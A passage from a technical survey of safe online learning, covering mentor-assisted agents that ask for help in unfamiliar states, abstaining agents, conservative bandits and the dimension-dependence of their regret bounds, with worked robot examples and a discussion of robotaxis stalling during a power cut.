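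*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) bounds the extra regret from estimation error in a much simpler problem. An agent built on a language model uses a signal, sorted into a fixed number of bins, to decide whether to ask for help. It learns how often each value occurs from labelled examples. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps the agent has taken and halves when the number of examples quadruples, so an agent that runs ten times as long needs 100 times as many labelled examples to keep the same bound.

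## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues replaced the prior and posterior of a Bayesian learner with a measure of similarity. Their agent records the states in which the mentor has answered, and asks again when none of them is similar enough to the current state. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that such an agent can become nearly as safe as its mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, published in a journal in 2026, extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.

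### The model

At step t the agent sees a state x_t. It either takes an action a_t of its own or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action, m(x_t). As before, the payoff μ(x_t, a_t) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving the run. Regret is the difference between two such products:

∏ μ(x_t, m(x_t)) − ∏ μ(x_t, a_t).

If the mentor's actions would give a 99% chance of survival and the agent's give 97%, the regret is 0.02. The aim is for both the regret and the share of time steps in which the agent asks for help to tend to zero as the horizon T grows.

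The agent sees the mentor's answers but never the payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever the payoffs are. Any guarantee therefore covers every payoff function that fits the assumptions.

### Local generalization

An answer from one state is useful in another only if the two states call for similar behaviour. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that some constant L satisfies

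|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for all states x and x′, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. The left side compares two actions in the same state x, namely the mentor's action there and the action the mentor would take in x′. Borrowing an answer from x′ therefore changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance.

SafeOpt's Lipschitz assumption instead compares the same action in different places. Suppose a robot rolls towards a staircase 10 centimetres at a time. Rolling is harmless at 10 centimetres or more from the edge and fatal any closer, so its payoff jumps from 1 to 0 and no Lipschitz constant L fits. But suppose the mentor only rolls when at least 60 centimetres from the edge. Copying a roll is fatal only within 10 centimetres of the edge, which is more than 50 centimetres from anywhere the mentor rolled, so an L of 2 per metre is enough.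 If the mentor keeps rolling until 11 centimetres from the edge, L has to be 100 per metre, which makes the mentor harder to learn from.

If the payoffs are Lipschitz continuous with constant L and the mentor always takes the safest action, local generalization follows with constant 2L.

The distance depends on how the designer encodes the state. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry similar cancer risks, so a good encoding puts them close together. If the risk rose abruptly above 3 millimetres, a good encoding would put them far apart. The agent needs only the distances from the current state to the recorded states, so it doesn't need to know L. However, L multiplies the bound on regret, so a designer who doesn't know L can't calculate how safe the agent is.

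Without local generalization, even a simple mentor can be impossible to learn from. Suppose any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, and the mentor brakes only within one short interval whose position the agent doesn't know. An agent that asks rarely will probably never ask inside that interval, so it cannot tell where to brake. Plaut and colleagues proved that its worst-case regret tends to 1.

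### Why rare questions fail in general

Local generalization is not enough by itself either. Under the main negative theorem, if the share of time steps on which an agent asks for help tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1. This means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environment where the mentor never would.

The proof divides the range of inputs from 0 to 1 into f sections of equal length. A coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is right there. The right action has a payoff of 1. The wrong action also has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section, but its payoff falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, which is the steepest drop that local generalization allows. Because both actions are safe at every edge, the right action in one section gives no information about the right action in the next.

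Suppose L is 1, the run has a million steps with uniformly random inputs, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. The adversary picks 2,000 sections.

1. The agent learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest.
2. It guesses wrong in about 500 sections. With about 500 inputs in each, that makes 250,000 wrong actions.
3. A wrong action has an average risk of 1/(4f), or 1 in 8,000, so the risks add up to about 31.
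4. The chance of survival is roughly e⁻³¹, which is less than one in a trillion.

The number of sections, f, must lie between the number of questions and the number of steps, T. With too few sections, the agent can ask for help in every one. With as many sections as steps, each error lowers the chance of survival so little that an agent that is always wrong still survives with a probability of at least about e^(−L/2), or 61% when L is 1. The proof sets f to the geometric mean of the number of questions and T. It holds even if the agent knows L and the whole input sequence in advance.

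### How complicated the mentor can be

The construction needs a mentor whose policy contains a separate arbitrary choice for each section, and the number of sections grows with T. The positive results assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, which rules this out. They use two standard measures of complexity from learning theory.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a policy class is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every combination of answers. Suppose each policy drives when the floor's wetness is below some threshold and waits otherwise. Either answer is possible on a single floor, but given two floors, no policy waits on the drier one and drives on the wetter one, so the VC dimension is 1.

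The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on any deterministic learner by choosing inputs one at a time, provided some policy in the class agrees with all the answers. It is at most log₂ N for a class of N policies, by the halving argument. It is infinite for thresholds that can take any value between 0 and 1, because the adversary can always ask about the middle of the range that is still uncertain and declare the learner's prediction wrong, and some threshold will still fit all the answers so far.

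An adversary needs very precise control over the inputs to do this. A finite VC dimension is therefore enough if the inputs are σ-smooth, meaning that the probability of any set of inputs is at most 1/σ times its probability under a fixed baseline distribution. With a uniform baseline and σ = 0.1, the adversary can concentrate all the inputs on a tenth of the range, but no less.

The theorems require either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension with smooth inputs. Either condition also makes ordinary online learning possible, where no error is catastrophic.

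### The algorithm

*Safe Learning* gives a concrete algorithm for two actions. The designer chooses the horizon T, a distance ε within which a state counts as familiar, and an expected number of random checks, k. The agent starts with an empty record and a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, all with equal weight. At each step it does the following:

1. It observes the state.
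2. It draws a proposed action at random. The probability of each action is the total weight of the candidates that recommend it.
3. It searches its record for the nearest state in which the mentor took the proposed action.
4. If there is no such state within ε, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the case to the record.
5. If there is one, it takes the proposed action without asking for permission.
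6. In either case, it makes a random check with probability k/T. It finds out what the mentor would do, asking if it hasn't already, and divides the weight of every candidate that disagrees by e, or about 2.7.

The random checks teach the agent to predict the mentor, and the distance test limits the harm from wrong predictions. An answer from step 4 changes the weights only if a random check happens at the same time, because the proof requires training on a random sample of steps. In Plaut and colleagues' version, a random check in a familiar state doesn't change the agent's action, even if the mentor disagrees. The safety argument holds equally well if the agent switches to the mentor's action.

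### Ten steps on a wet landing

Suppose a robot measures the wetness of a landing on a scale from 0 to 1 and must decide whether to drive across or wait. It has four candidate policies, under which it drives when the wetness is below a threshold of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The mentor's threshold is 0.6, but the robot doesn't know this. For illustration, ε is 0.1 and random checks happen at steps 4 and 9.

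| Step | Wetness | Chance of proposing to drive | Proposal | Nearest record of that action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 75% | Drive | None | Asks, then drives |
| 2 | 0.35 | 75% | Drive | 0.30 | Drives |
| 3 | 0.70 | 25% | Wait | None | Asks, then waits |
| 4 | 0.55 | 50% | Drive | 0.30 | Asks, then drives (random check) |
| 5 | 0.75 | 37% | Wait | 0.70 | Waits |
| 6 | 0.50 | 73% | Wait | 0.70 | Asks, then drives |
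| 7 | 0.64 | 37% | Drive | 0.55 | Drives (error) |
| 8 | 0.10 | 100% | Drive | 0.30 | Asks, then drives |
| 9 | 0.66 | 37% | Wait | 0.70 | Waits (random check) |
| 10 | 0.68 | 17% | Wait | 0.70 | Waits |

The robot asks six questions, including the random check at step 9. At step 6 its proposal is wrong, but it has no record of the mentor waiting on a similar floor, so it asks and the mentor corrects it. At step 8 it asks even though all four candidates agree, because it has no record of a floor that dry.

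The robot makes its only error at step 7. It proposes to drive and finds that the mentor drove at 0.55, which is 0.09 away and so within the 0.1 threshold. The mentor waited at 0.70, which is closer, but the algorithm checks only inputs where the mentor took the proposed action. Under local generalization with L = 0.01, driving raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009.

### Multiplying the errors by their cost

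The bound on total risk is the expected number of errors multiplied by the largest possible cost of each.

In the smooth case with VC dimension d, a standard learner makes at most on the order of d log k + 1/σ errors over k checks. The checks are a random sample of the run, with one for every T/k steps on average, so the expected number of wrong proposals over the whole run is at most T/k times as large. Each wrong action costs at most Lε, because a recorded case within ε supports it. The difference between the two survival probabilities is no larger than the sum of these costs, which gives a regret of at most the order of

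Lε · (T/k) · (d log T + 1/σ).

Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) and k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. The figures below use these settings for a one-dimensional state with L = 1, and leave out constants and the factor d log T + 1/σ.

| Horizon T | Errors, T^(1/4) | Cost of each error, T^(−1/2) | Total regret, T^(−1/4) | Share of steps with a question |
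|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 3.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% |

The number of errors grows with T, but the loss from each error falls faster, so the total loss shrinks. The omitted factor matters in practice. With d = 1 and σ = 0.1, it is about 28 at the longest horizon, which raises the total from 0.01 to 0.28.

The distance test adds questions of its own, and these need a separate limit. Questions can fall within ε of earlier ones, so spacing alone does not limit their total number. At step 6, for example, the robot asked at 0.50 with a case on record at 0.55, because its proposal was wrong. The learner already limits the number of wrong proposals. When an unfamiliar proposal is right, the state must be more than ε from every earlier state of this kind in which the mentor took the same action. On a line of length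 1, at most about 1/ε states can be that far apart.

In n dimensions, the final bounds on survival regret and on the expected number of questions are of the order of

regret: L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)

questions: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ),

where D is the greatest distance between any two states the agent encounters, and the bound uses the average of Dⁿ. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, d stands for that instead and the terms with σ disappear. With more than two actions, the agent can run one copy of the learner per action, each predicting whether the mentor would take it, and both bounds grow in proportion to the number of actions. The exponents worsen quickly as n increases, which a later section works out.

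In one dimension, the regret of the algorithm in *Avoiding Catastrophe* shrinks faster, as T^(−1/3), but the number of questions it asks grows as T^(5/6) instead of T^(3/4). Over 100 million steps, that is about 4.6 million questions instead of one million, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### A sharper bound for thresholds

The earlier paper also shows that an agent with a mentor can sometimes learn a class that is impossible to learn in the standard model. With fully adversarial inputs, no ordinary learner can keep its errors sublinear for thresholds on a line, because their Littlestone dimension is infinite. Plaut and colleagues' agent can learn them by dividing the line into buckets of length 1/g, asking the mentor once in each bucket, and repeating the answer there. After T/g steps in the same bucket, it splits the bucket in half. It keeps the old answer for the half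 containing the input it asked about, and asks again when it next visits the other half.

A bucket causes errors only if the mentor's action changes somewhere inside it. It can then cause at most T/g errors, each costing at most L/g. Every split halves the cost, so the total for each change of action is at most

(LT/g²) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2LT/g².

If the mentor's policy divides the line into K segments, the regret is therefore at most 2LKT/g². The agent asks at most (D + 4)g questions. For a single threshold on a line of length 1, with 100 million steps and a g of one million, the regret is at most 0.0004L and the agent asks at most five million questions. These figures include all the constants. The method works only in one dimension, and the paper leaves open whether a finite VC dimension is enough for adversarial inputs in general.

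### From survival to reward

An agent that never moves may avoid every catastrophe but earn no reward. *Safe Learning* therefore requires the agent to earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, in an MDP with infinitely many states, possible traps and a single run without resets. The proof uses three reductions, each showing that a good algorithm for one problem gives a good algorithm for a harder one.

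1. The first starts with a learner that sees the right answer after every step. Running it only on the random checks gives a learner that sees few answers and makes at most T/k times as many errors as the original would make over k steps.
2. The second adds the distance test. A learner that makes few errors then becomes an agent with little risk of catastrophe.
3. The third shows that such an agent also earns nearly as much as its mentor. The algorithm stays the same.

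A designer can start from any suitable learner, but it has to be accurate. The usual learning bounds allow about √k errors over k steps, which Plaut and colleagues found too many for the last reduction. They assume that the policy class includes the mentor's policy and that this policy is always right, which reduces the number of errors to a logarithm or a constant.

For the third reduction, let s_t be the agent's state and s′_t the mentor's in a separate run from the same start. If r is the reward, the regret splits into two parts:

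E[Σ r(s′_t, m(s′_t)) − Σ r(s_t, m(s_t))] + E[Σ r(s_t, m(s_t)) − Σ r(s_t, a_t)].

The first part, due to states, is how much less the mentor would earn in the states the agent reaches than in those the mentor would reach itself. The second, due to actions, is how much less the agent earns than the mentor would in the same states. If the robot has fallen down the stairs and can no longer earn anything, the second part is zero from then on and the first accounts for the entire loss. Definitions of regret that forgive earlier errors leave out the first part.

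The part due to actions is at most the number of errors, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and so each wrong action loses at most 1.

The part due to states takes four steps:

1. At each step, consider the set of states for which the mentor's probability of being there exceeds the agent's by the most. This gap is zero at the start, since both begin in the same way.
2. The gap can grow only when the agent's action differs from the mentor's choice in the same state. The growth is at most the resulting change in the chance of moving into some set of states.
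3. The chance of moving into a given set is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the state and the action, so the proof can treat it as a payoff.
4. The survival guarantee covers every payoff function at once, so all the growth over the run adds up to at most R, the bound on the sum of the payoff shortfalls. The expected reward at each step therefore differs by at most R, and over T steps by at most TR.

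This is why the proof needs subconstant regret for survival. A single divergence can cost the agent all its later reward, so R has to tend to zero for TR to grow more slowly than T. Adding the two parts gives a reward regret of at most the order of

L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ).

In one dimension, with L equal to 1 and the last factor left out, an agent scores about a million points, or 1%, less than its mentor over 100 million steps. The bound on the number of questions is the same as before.

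Earlier regret bounds for agents with outside help in multichain MDPs, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues, grow in proportion to the number of states, so they don't cover infinite state spaces. Plaut and colleagues also note that in 2012 Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko obtained the same exponent, (2n+1)/(2n+2), for infinite state spaces in which the agent can always recover. Allowing traps doesn't change the exponent if the agent has a mentor and the other assumptions hold.

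### What the assumptions require

The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is dangerous. It also doesn't ensure that the agent will do better than a safe but mediocre mentor. The agent learns only from the mentor's choices, so if the mentor earns 0.6 per trip when 1 is possible, the theorem guarantees only about 0.6. Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor because it knows the rewards.

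The mentor also has to be consistent and available. The model assumes that the mentor always chooses the same action in a given state. If a tired human gives one wrong answer, the agent may store it for the rest of the run and use it to justify the same mistake in any state within ε of the original. A robot that takes ten steps per second completes 100 million steps in about 116 days. A million questions over that time is one every ten seconds on average, and the robot must wait for each answer before it moves.

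If the mentor's policy lies outside the known class, the learner may never stop making errors. Suppose 1% of its actions are wrong throughout a run of 100 million steps in one dimension. The distance test still limits the loss from each error to 0.0001L, but a million errors add up to 100L, so the bound guarantees nothing unless L is below 0.01. A larger class is more likely to contain the mentor's policy, but it is harder to learn and to compute with. The list of candidates may contain up to (41T)^d policies for T steps in d dimensions, which is about 4 billion for this run and 2 × 10¹⁹ for a run of the same length in two dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

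Smooth inputs are a strong assumption when a machine's actions have predictable results. If a robot's next tile is certain, the baseline distribution has to give that tile a probability of at least σ. If each of the 100 tiles on a floor can be the certain next tile, σ can be at most 1%, so 1/σ is at least 100. If the robot moves perfectly predictably in a continuous space and can reach infinitely many positions, no positive σ works, and the designer has to rely on a finite Littlestone dimension. Rounding can make the dimension finite. For example, if the robot stores its threshold as a 32-bit number, there are at most 2³² policies, so the dimension is at most 32.

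The reward theorem also requires local generalization for next-state probabilities, which is much more demanding than requiring it for survival. On the wet landing, the mentor drives at a wetness of 0.59 and waits at 0.61. Even if both actions are safe at 0.61, they lead to different places, so L has to be at least 1/0.02 = 50. In one dimension, the bound on the state gap stays above 1 until T exceeds about 6 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. For floors with wetness 0.599 and 0.601, L has to be at least 500, and the threshold rises to about 60 billion steps. If the wetness can come arbitrarily close to 0.6 on both sides, no L works unless the encoding leaves a gap around 0.6.

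The designer also has to know the horizon T in advance. Plaut and colleagues suggest removing this requirement with the standard doubling trick, in which the agent would run the algorithm for a short horizon, then restart it with a horizon twice as long, and so on. But when the goal is survival, the risks of all the phases add up, and the early ones are the largest. If the first phase lasts 10,000 steps and has a bound of 0.1, the bounds for an unlimited run in one dimension add up to about 0.63. The guarantee therefore no longer shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer.

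The agent must see everything relevant to safety and measure distances perfectly. If the robot's sensors can't detect oil, an oily landing is at distance zero from a clean one, so the robot treats it as familiar and drives on without asking. Even with complete information, recognising unfamiliar inputs reliably is an open problem in machine learning. The bound in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* allows for errors in estimating when to ask, but it grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it would not keep the total risk of catastrophe small over a long run. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) approaches the problem experimentally, with a benchmark for methods that learn to coordinate with an expert.

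## Declining to act when no help is available

A robot that asks a question every ten seconds needs a mentor who is always available. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no mentor to ask. In each round, the agent sees an input, then either follows an existing policy or abstains.

Suppose a manufacturer trains a robot's cleaning program on one kind of floor, then sends the robot out alone. At each door the robot measures the floor, then either runs the program or stays outside. Staying outside gives a reward of 0 and teaches the robot nothing. Running the program gives a reward of at most 1 on average, but there is no limit on how much it can lose.

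The positive result makes these assumptions:

- The inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which the designer doesn't need to know. The robot's choices therefore have no effect on which floors it meets later.
- The average reward for acting is Lipschitz with constant L.
- At one known familiar point, which the paper places at the origin, acting has a positive average reward.
- The noise in the rewards has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
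- The designer knows L, σ and the horizon T.

The second and third assumptions together imply that acting at a distance d from the familiar point loses less than Ld on average. A sudden edge, such as the top of a staircase, would again break the Lipschitz assumption.

### Why the agent must be cautious, and when caution fails

The first negative result is that an agent can have infinite expected regret if it acts in the first round whatever the input is, as standard bandit algorithms do when they begin by trying every action. Suppose the reward for acting on an input x is 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the familiar point, and the average of ‖x‖ is infinite. Abstaining earns 0, so acting in the first round causes a regret of at least L‖x‖ − 1, which is infinite on average.

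The average distance of inputs from the centre can be infinite even if most inputs are close to it. Under the Cauchy distribution, half of all inputs lie within 1 of the centre, but distances between 10 and 100 add about 1.5 to the average, and each further tenfold range adds about the same amount. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before the first action doesn't help, because the next input is just as likely to be extreme.

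The second result shows that caution has limits. Suppose every input lies at distance T. Acting always earns 1 in one possible world and 1 − L‖x‖ in the other.

1. The agent gets no information until it first acts, so the probability q that it ever acts is the same in both worlds.
2. If it acts in the second world, its first action loses LT − 1. The expected regret there is at least q(LT − 1).
3. If it never acts in the first world, it misses a reward of 1 in every round. The expected regret there is at least (1 − q)T.
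4. Either q or 1 − q is at least 1/2, so in one of the worlds the regret is at least the smaller of (LT − 1)/2 and T/2.

Both of these grow in proportion to T, so no agent can guarantee sublinear regret. This proof uses inputs that move further away as the horizon grows. If the inputs instead come from a fixed distribution, most of them eventually count as close, and learning becomes possible.

### A trusted ball divided into cells

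The algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the familiar point and divides it into cubic cells with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. In each round it does the following:

1. If the input lies outside every cell that touches the ball, the agent abstains.
2. Otherwise, it looks up the number of times k it has acted in that cell and the average reward μ̂ it received there.
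3. It abstains if μ̂ + γ(k) + L√n·w is below zero. The term γ(k) allows for noise and shrinks as 1/√k, and the last term allows for differences within the cell.
4. If the sum is zero or more, or if it has never acted in the cell, it acts and updates the average.

Once the agent gives up on a cell, it never acts there again. Inside the ball, it treats every cell as worth trying until the data show otherwise, the reverse of SafeOpt's rule. The agent will therefore make harmful choices, but the ball limits the average loss from each one to about L ln T.

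The expected regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T).

The first part is the loss from learning inside the ball. If acting in a cell loses μ on average, the agent needs about σ² ln T/μ² tries to detect this and loses μ on each, so the total loss in the cell is about σ² ln T/μ. This total is largest when μ is small, but when μ is close to Lw, the agent may never stop acting there, and each action then loses only about Lw. Smaller cells reduce the loss per action but increase the number of cells to test, and the chosen w balances these two effects.

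The second part is the reward the agent may lose by abstaining outside the ball, up to 1 each time. For normally distributed inputs, this loss tends to zero. For Cauchy inputs, the share of rounds outside the ball is about 0.64/ln T, so squaring the horizon only halves it. The total is still sublinear for every fixed distribution, though the first part gets much worse with more dimensions, as the next section explains.

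### Half a million floors

Suppose the robot describes each floor by one number x, the reward for cleaning is 1 − |x|, and the inputs follow the Cauchy distribution. L and σ are both 1, and T is 500,000. The robot should clean when x is between −1 and 1 and stay outside otherwise.

The ball extends 13.1 in each direction and contains about 2,080 cells, each 0.0126 wide. The table shows what happens in four of them if the average rewards match their true values. It uses the standard constant for γ(k).

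| Distance from the familiar point | Average reward for acting | Inputs in the cell during the run | Times the robot acts | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.1 | 907 | 907 (never gives up) | 91 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 617 | 448 | 224 |
| 3 | −2 | 200 | 27 | 54 |
| 11 | −10 | 16 | 2 | 20 |

Over all the cells, the robot loses roughly 70,000, about half of what it would lose by never cleaning. Most of this loss is avoidable, because the algorithm tests each cell separately even though, after 27 bad results at a distance of 3, smoothness implies that the next cell is almost as bad. Liaw and Plaut suggest sharing data between neighbouring cells as a possible improvement.

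The robot stays outside on the 4.8% of floors beyond the ball, or about 24,000 floors. With this reward function, it loses no reward by doing so. If cleaning earned 1 on every floor, staying outside would forgo a reward of about 24,000. But acting on distant inputs could lose far more. The most distant of 500,000 Cauchy inputs typically lies about 460,000 from the centre, so with a reward of 1 − |x|, a single attempt there would lose more than three times as much as the robot could earn in the whole run.

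The theorem itself guarantees little for a run of this length. The bound in its first part exceeds T until T reaches about 500 million rounds, ignoring constants, or more than 10¹⁷ with the constants from the proof.

### The simulations

Liaw and Plaut simulated this one-dimensional problem with horizons of up to 500,000 rounds and 10 random seeds. They tested two reward functions, 1 and 1 − |x|, each with inputs drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 5 and from the Cauchy distribution. The noise had a variance of 1. They compared their algorithm with always acting, always abstaining and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard learner that also divides the inputs into cells but explores cells no matter how far away they are.

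The table shows the expected regrets that this design implies for always acting and always abstaining at the longest horizon. The last two columns summarise the simulation results.

| Inputs | Reward for acting | Always act | Always abstain | Lipschitz UCB1 | Cautious algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 500,000 | Good | Good |
| Cauchy | 1 | 0 | 500,000 | Good | Good |
| Normal | 1 − \|x\| | 480,000 | 88,000 | Good | Good |
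| Cauchy | 1 − \|x\| | Infinite | 140,000 | Very poor | Good |

Caution was decisive only in the last case, where distant inputs were both common and dangerous. With the reward 1 − |x|, the number of cells the cautious algorithm gave up on rose quickly and then levelled off. Liaw and Plaut present these simulations as an illustration, not a rigorous test. They also satisfy every assumption of the theorem, so they don't show how the algorithm performs when L is wrong or inputs drift over time.

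### Irreparable only for a fixed horizon

If an agent can earn at most 1 per round, a loss of 1,000 wipes out everything it could earn in 1,000 rounds, but it can make up for that loss over a million rounds. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that every error in their model stops being catastrophic if the number of rounds, T, is large enough, and suggest studying inescapable traps instead.

Because the radius of the ball is ln T, a robot built for a longer run tries more dangerous floors. Suppose that acting at a distance of 16 causes a fall, which the designer scores as a loss of 15. A robot built for 500,000 rounds never acts at that distance, because its ball has a radius of only 13.1. A robot built for 10 million rounds has a ball of radius 16.1, so it acts the first time it meets such a floor. By contrast, Plaut and colleagues' agent, which asks a mentor, gets more careful as the horizon grows.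 If the fall destroys the robot or kills someone, the extra rounds do not compensate for it, so the designer would have to set a fixed limit on the radius.

The choice of units matters too. If the designer switches from centimetres to millimetres, a ball of radius ln T covers only a tenth of the original distance. The theorem holds in both cases because it concerns long horizons, but a robot with a limited working life may behave very differently depending on the units.

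### Conservative bandits

Abstaining gives the agent a fixed reward to fall back on. The learner in *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) also has a fallback, a default action with average reward μ₀, along with K alternatives. But after every round, its total expected reward must be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the default would have earned. The paper gives the example of a company that wants to test new web pages but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

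Each use of the default adds αμ₀ to a budget that the learner draws on to explore. If α is 10% and a new page might earn nothing, nine rounds with the old page allow one trial of the new one. Wu and colleagues proposed a learner that tries the most promising alternative whenever a pessimistic estimate of the budget allows it, and otherwise uses the default. With high probability, it meets the limit in every round, and its regret over T rounds is of the order of √(KT) + K/(αμ₀), ignoring logarithms. With 10 alternatives, α still at 10%, a μ₀ of 0.5 and a million rounds, this is about 3,400. Building up the whole budget before exploring would give about 63,000. They proved that no algorithm can avoid the extra K/(αμ₀) in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms.

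The budget works because average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so one trial can lose at most one round's reward. No budget can cover a loss of unlimited size, and safety slack in a constrained problem has the same weakness. Liaw and Plaut replace the limit on each loss with a limit on how fast losses grow with distance.

If the learner doesn't know the default's reward, it can be more cautious than necessary. Suppose a new page is identical to the old one and both earn between 0.5 and 0.9. Comparing the worst case for the new page with 90% of the best case for the old one gives 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31, so the learner rejects the new page. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) avoids this by bounding the difference directly. In simulations with varied past data, this reduced use of the default from 88.2% of rounds to 19.4%, and reassessing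 earlier decisions with newer data reduced it to 0.5%. Cheng notes that a learner without a fallback of certified nonnegative reward has to stop when no action qualifies.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Stopping is safe for a robot outside a room, but often not for a vehicle in traffic. When an automated vehicle can no longer cope, regulations require it to seek a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that this condition is only the least risky state available and may still be unsafe. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, criticise the underlying assumption that less motion means less risk. One of their examples is a driverless car in Austin that reportedly stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting.

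During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the local transport authority, SFCTA. At least three of them hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog. The company is now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively.

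Liaw and Plaut's model assumes that inputs are independent and that abstaining always earns zero, however many other agents are abstaining nearby. Neither assumption holds for self-driving cars during a power cut, when thousands of unfamiliar inputs arrive together and each stopped car makes stopping more harmful for the next one.

A designer who knows how much harm stopping does in each situation can correct for it by measuring rewards relative to stopping. The theorem still applies if the relative reward is Lipschitz, bounded above and positive at the familiar point. But stopping safely takes skill. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a vehicle has to analyse its surroundings to minimise risk, and warns that simply stopping may leave the risk unacceptably high. An unfamiliar situation can impair that analysis when the vehicle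 needs it to stop safely.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. If a vehicle pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, it would then arguably belong in a lower class of automation. But no such standard can guarantee a safe option in every situation. If a car reaches a level crossing and can't tell whether stopping or driving on will put it in the path of a train, its choice is like the one between the two doors in the Heaven or Hell problem.

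## How the bounds grow with dimension

A robot arm with six joints needs 12 numbers to describe its state, an angle and a speed for each joint. Dividing the range of each number into 10 intervals gives a trillion (10¹²) possible states. Most bounds for finite environments grow at least in proportion to the number of states. With five actions and the settings used earlier for a floor of 100 tiles, the corrected bound for barrier learning rises from 216,000 samples for the floor to about 9 × 10¹⁵ for the arm. At ten samples per second, collecting them would take about 29 million years. This division is also coarse, since each angle interval is 18 degrees wide for a joint that turns through 180 degrees. Making every interval a tenth as wide would give 10²⁴ states.

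Bounds for continuous spaces don't count cells directly, but the number of dimensions appears in their exponents.

### A billion steps in 1, 10 and 100 dimensions

Plaut and colleagues' agent asks a mentor about unfamiliar states. The bounds on its survival regret and on the share of steps on which it asks both shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions. Liaw and Plaut's agent can abstain but has no mentor. It loses at most about T^(−1/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) per step, plus an allowance for distant inputs. The table evaluates these formulas for a billion steps and leaves out constants and all other factors.

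| | 1 dimension | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor: T^(−1/(2n+2)) | 0.006 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Mentor: steps until this factor reaches 0.01 | 10⁸ | 10⁴⁴ | 10⁴⁰⁴ |
| Abstention: bound on the loss per step | 0.43 | 5 × 10¹³ | 10¹³³ |
| Abstention: the same without the logarithms | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

An agent that always abstains loses at most 1 per step, so the abstention bound guarantees nothing while it is above 1. In two dimensions, the bound is about 50 per step after a billion steps and stays above 1 until T reaches about 10²⁰. In ten dimensions, it stays above 1 until T reaches about 10³⁹⁰, so it guarantees nothing in practice.

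The omitted factors make the mentor bounds worse too. The bound on regret contains log T, which is about 21 here, so the bound is above 1 in ten dimensions even for the simplest class of mentor policies. The bound on questions contains Dⁿ, where D is the greatest distance between two states the agent encounters. In a cube with sides of length 1, D can be as large as √n, so Dⁿ can reach 100,000 in ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

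### Covering a space with balls

Both agents rely on earlier experience near the current state, so they need an example close to every state they might meet. Each example covers a ball of radius ε. Halving ε halves the ball's width in every dimension, so covering an n-dimensional space takes about 2ⁿ times as many balls. That is twice as many in one dimension, 1,024 times as many in ten and about 10³⁰ times as many in a hundred.

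*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the standard definitions. The covering number of a space is the smallest number of sets of diameter at most ε that cover it. The covering dimension is the smallest d for which this number never exceeds a constant times ε^(−d). The covering dimension of an ordinary cube is its number of coordinates.

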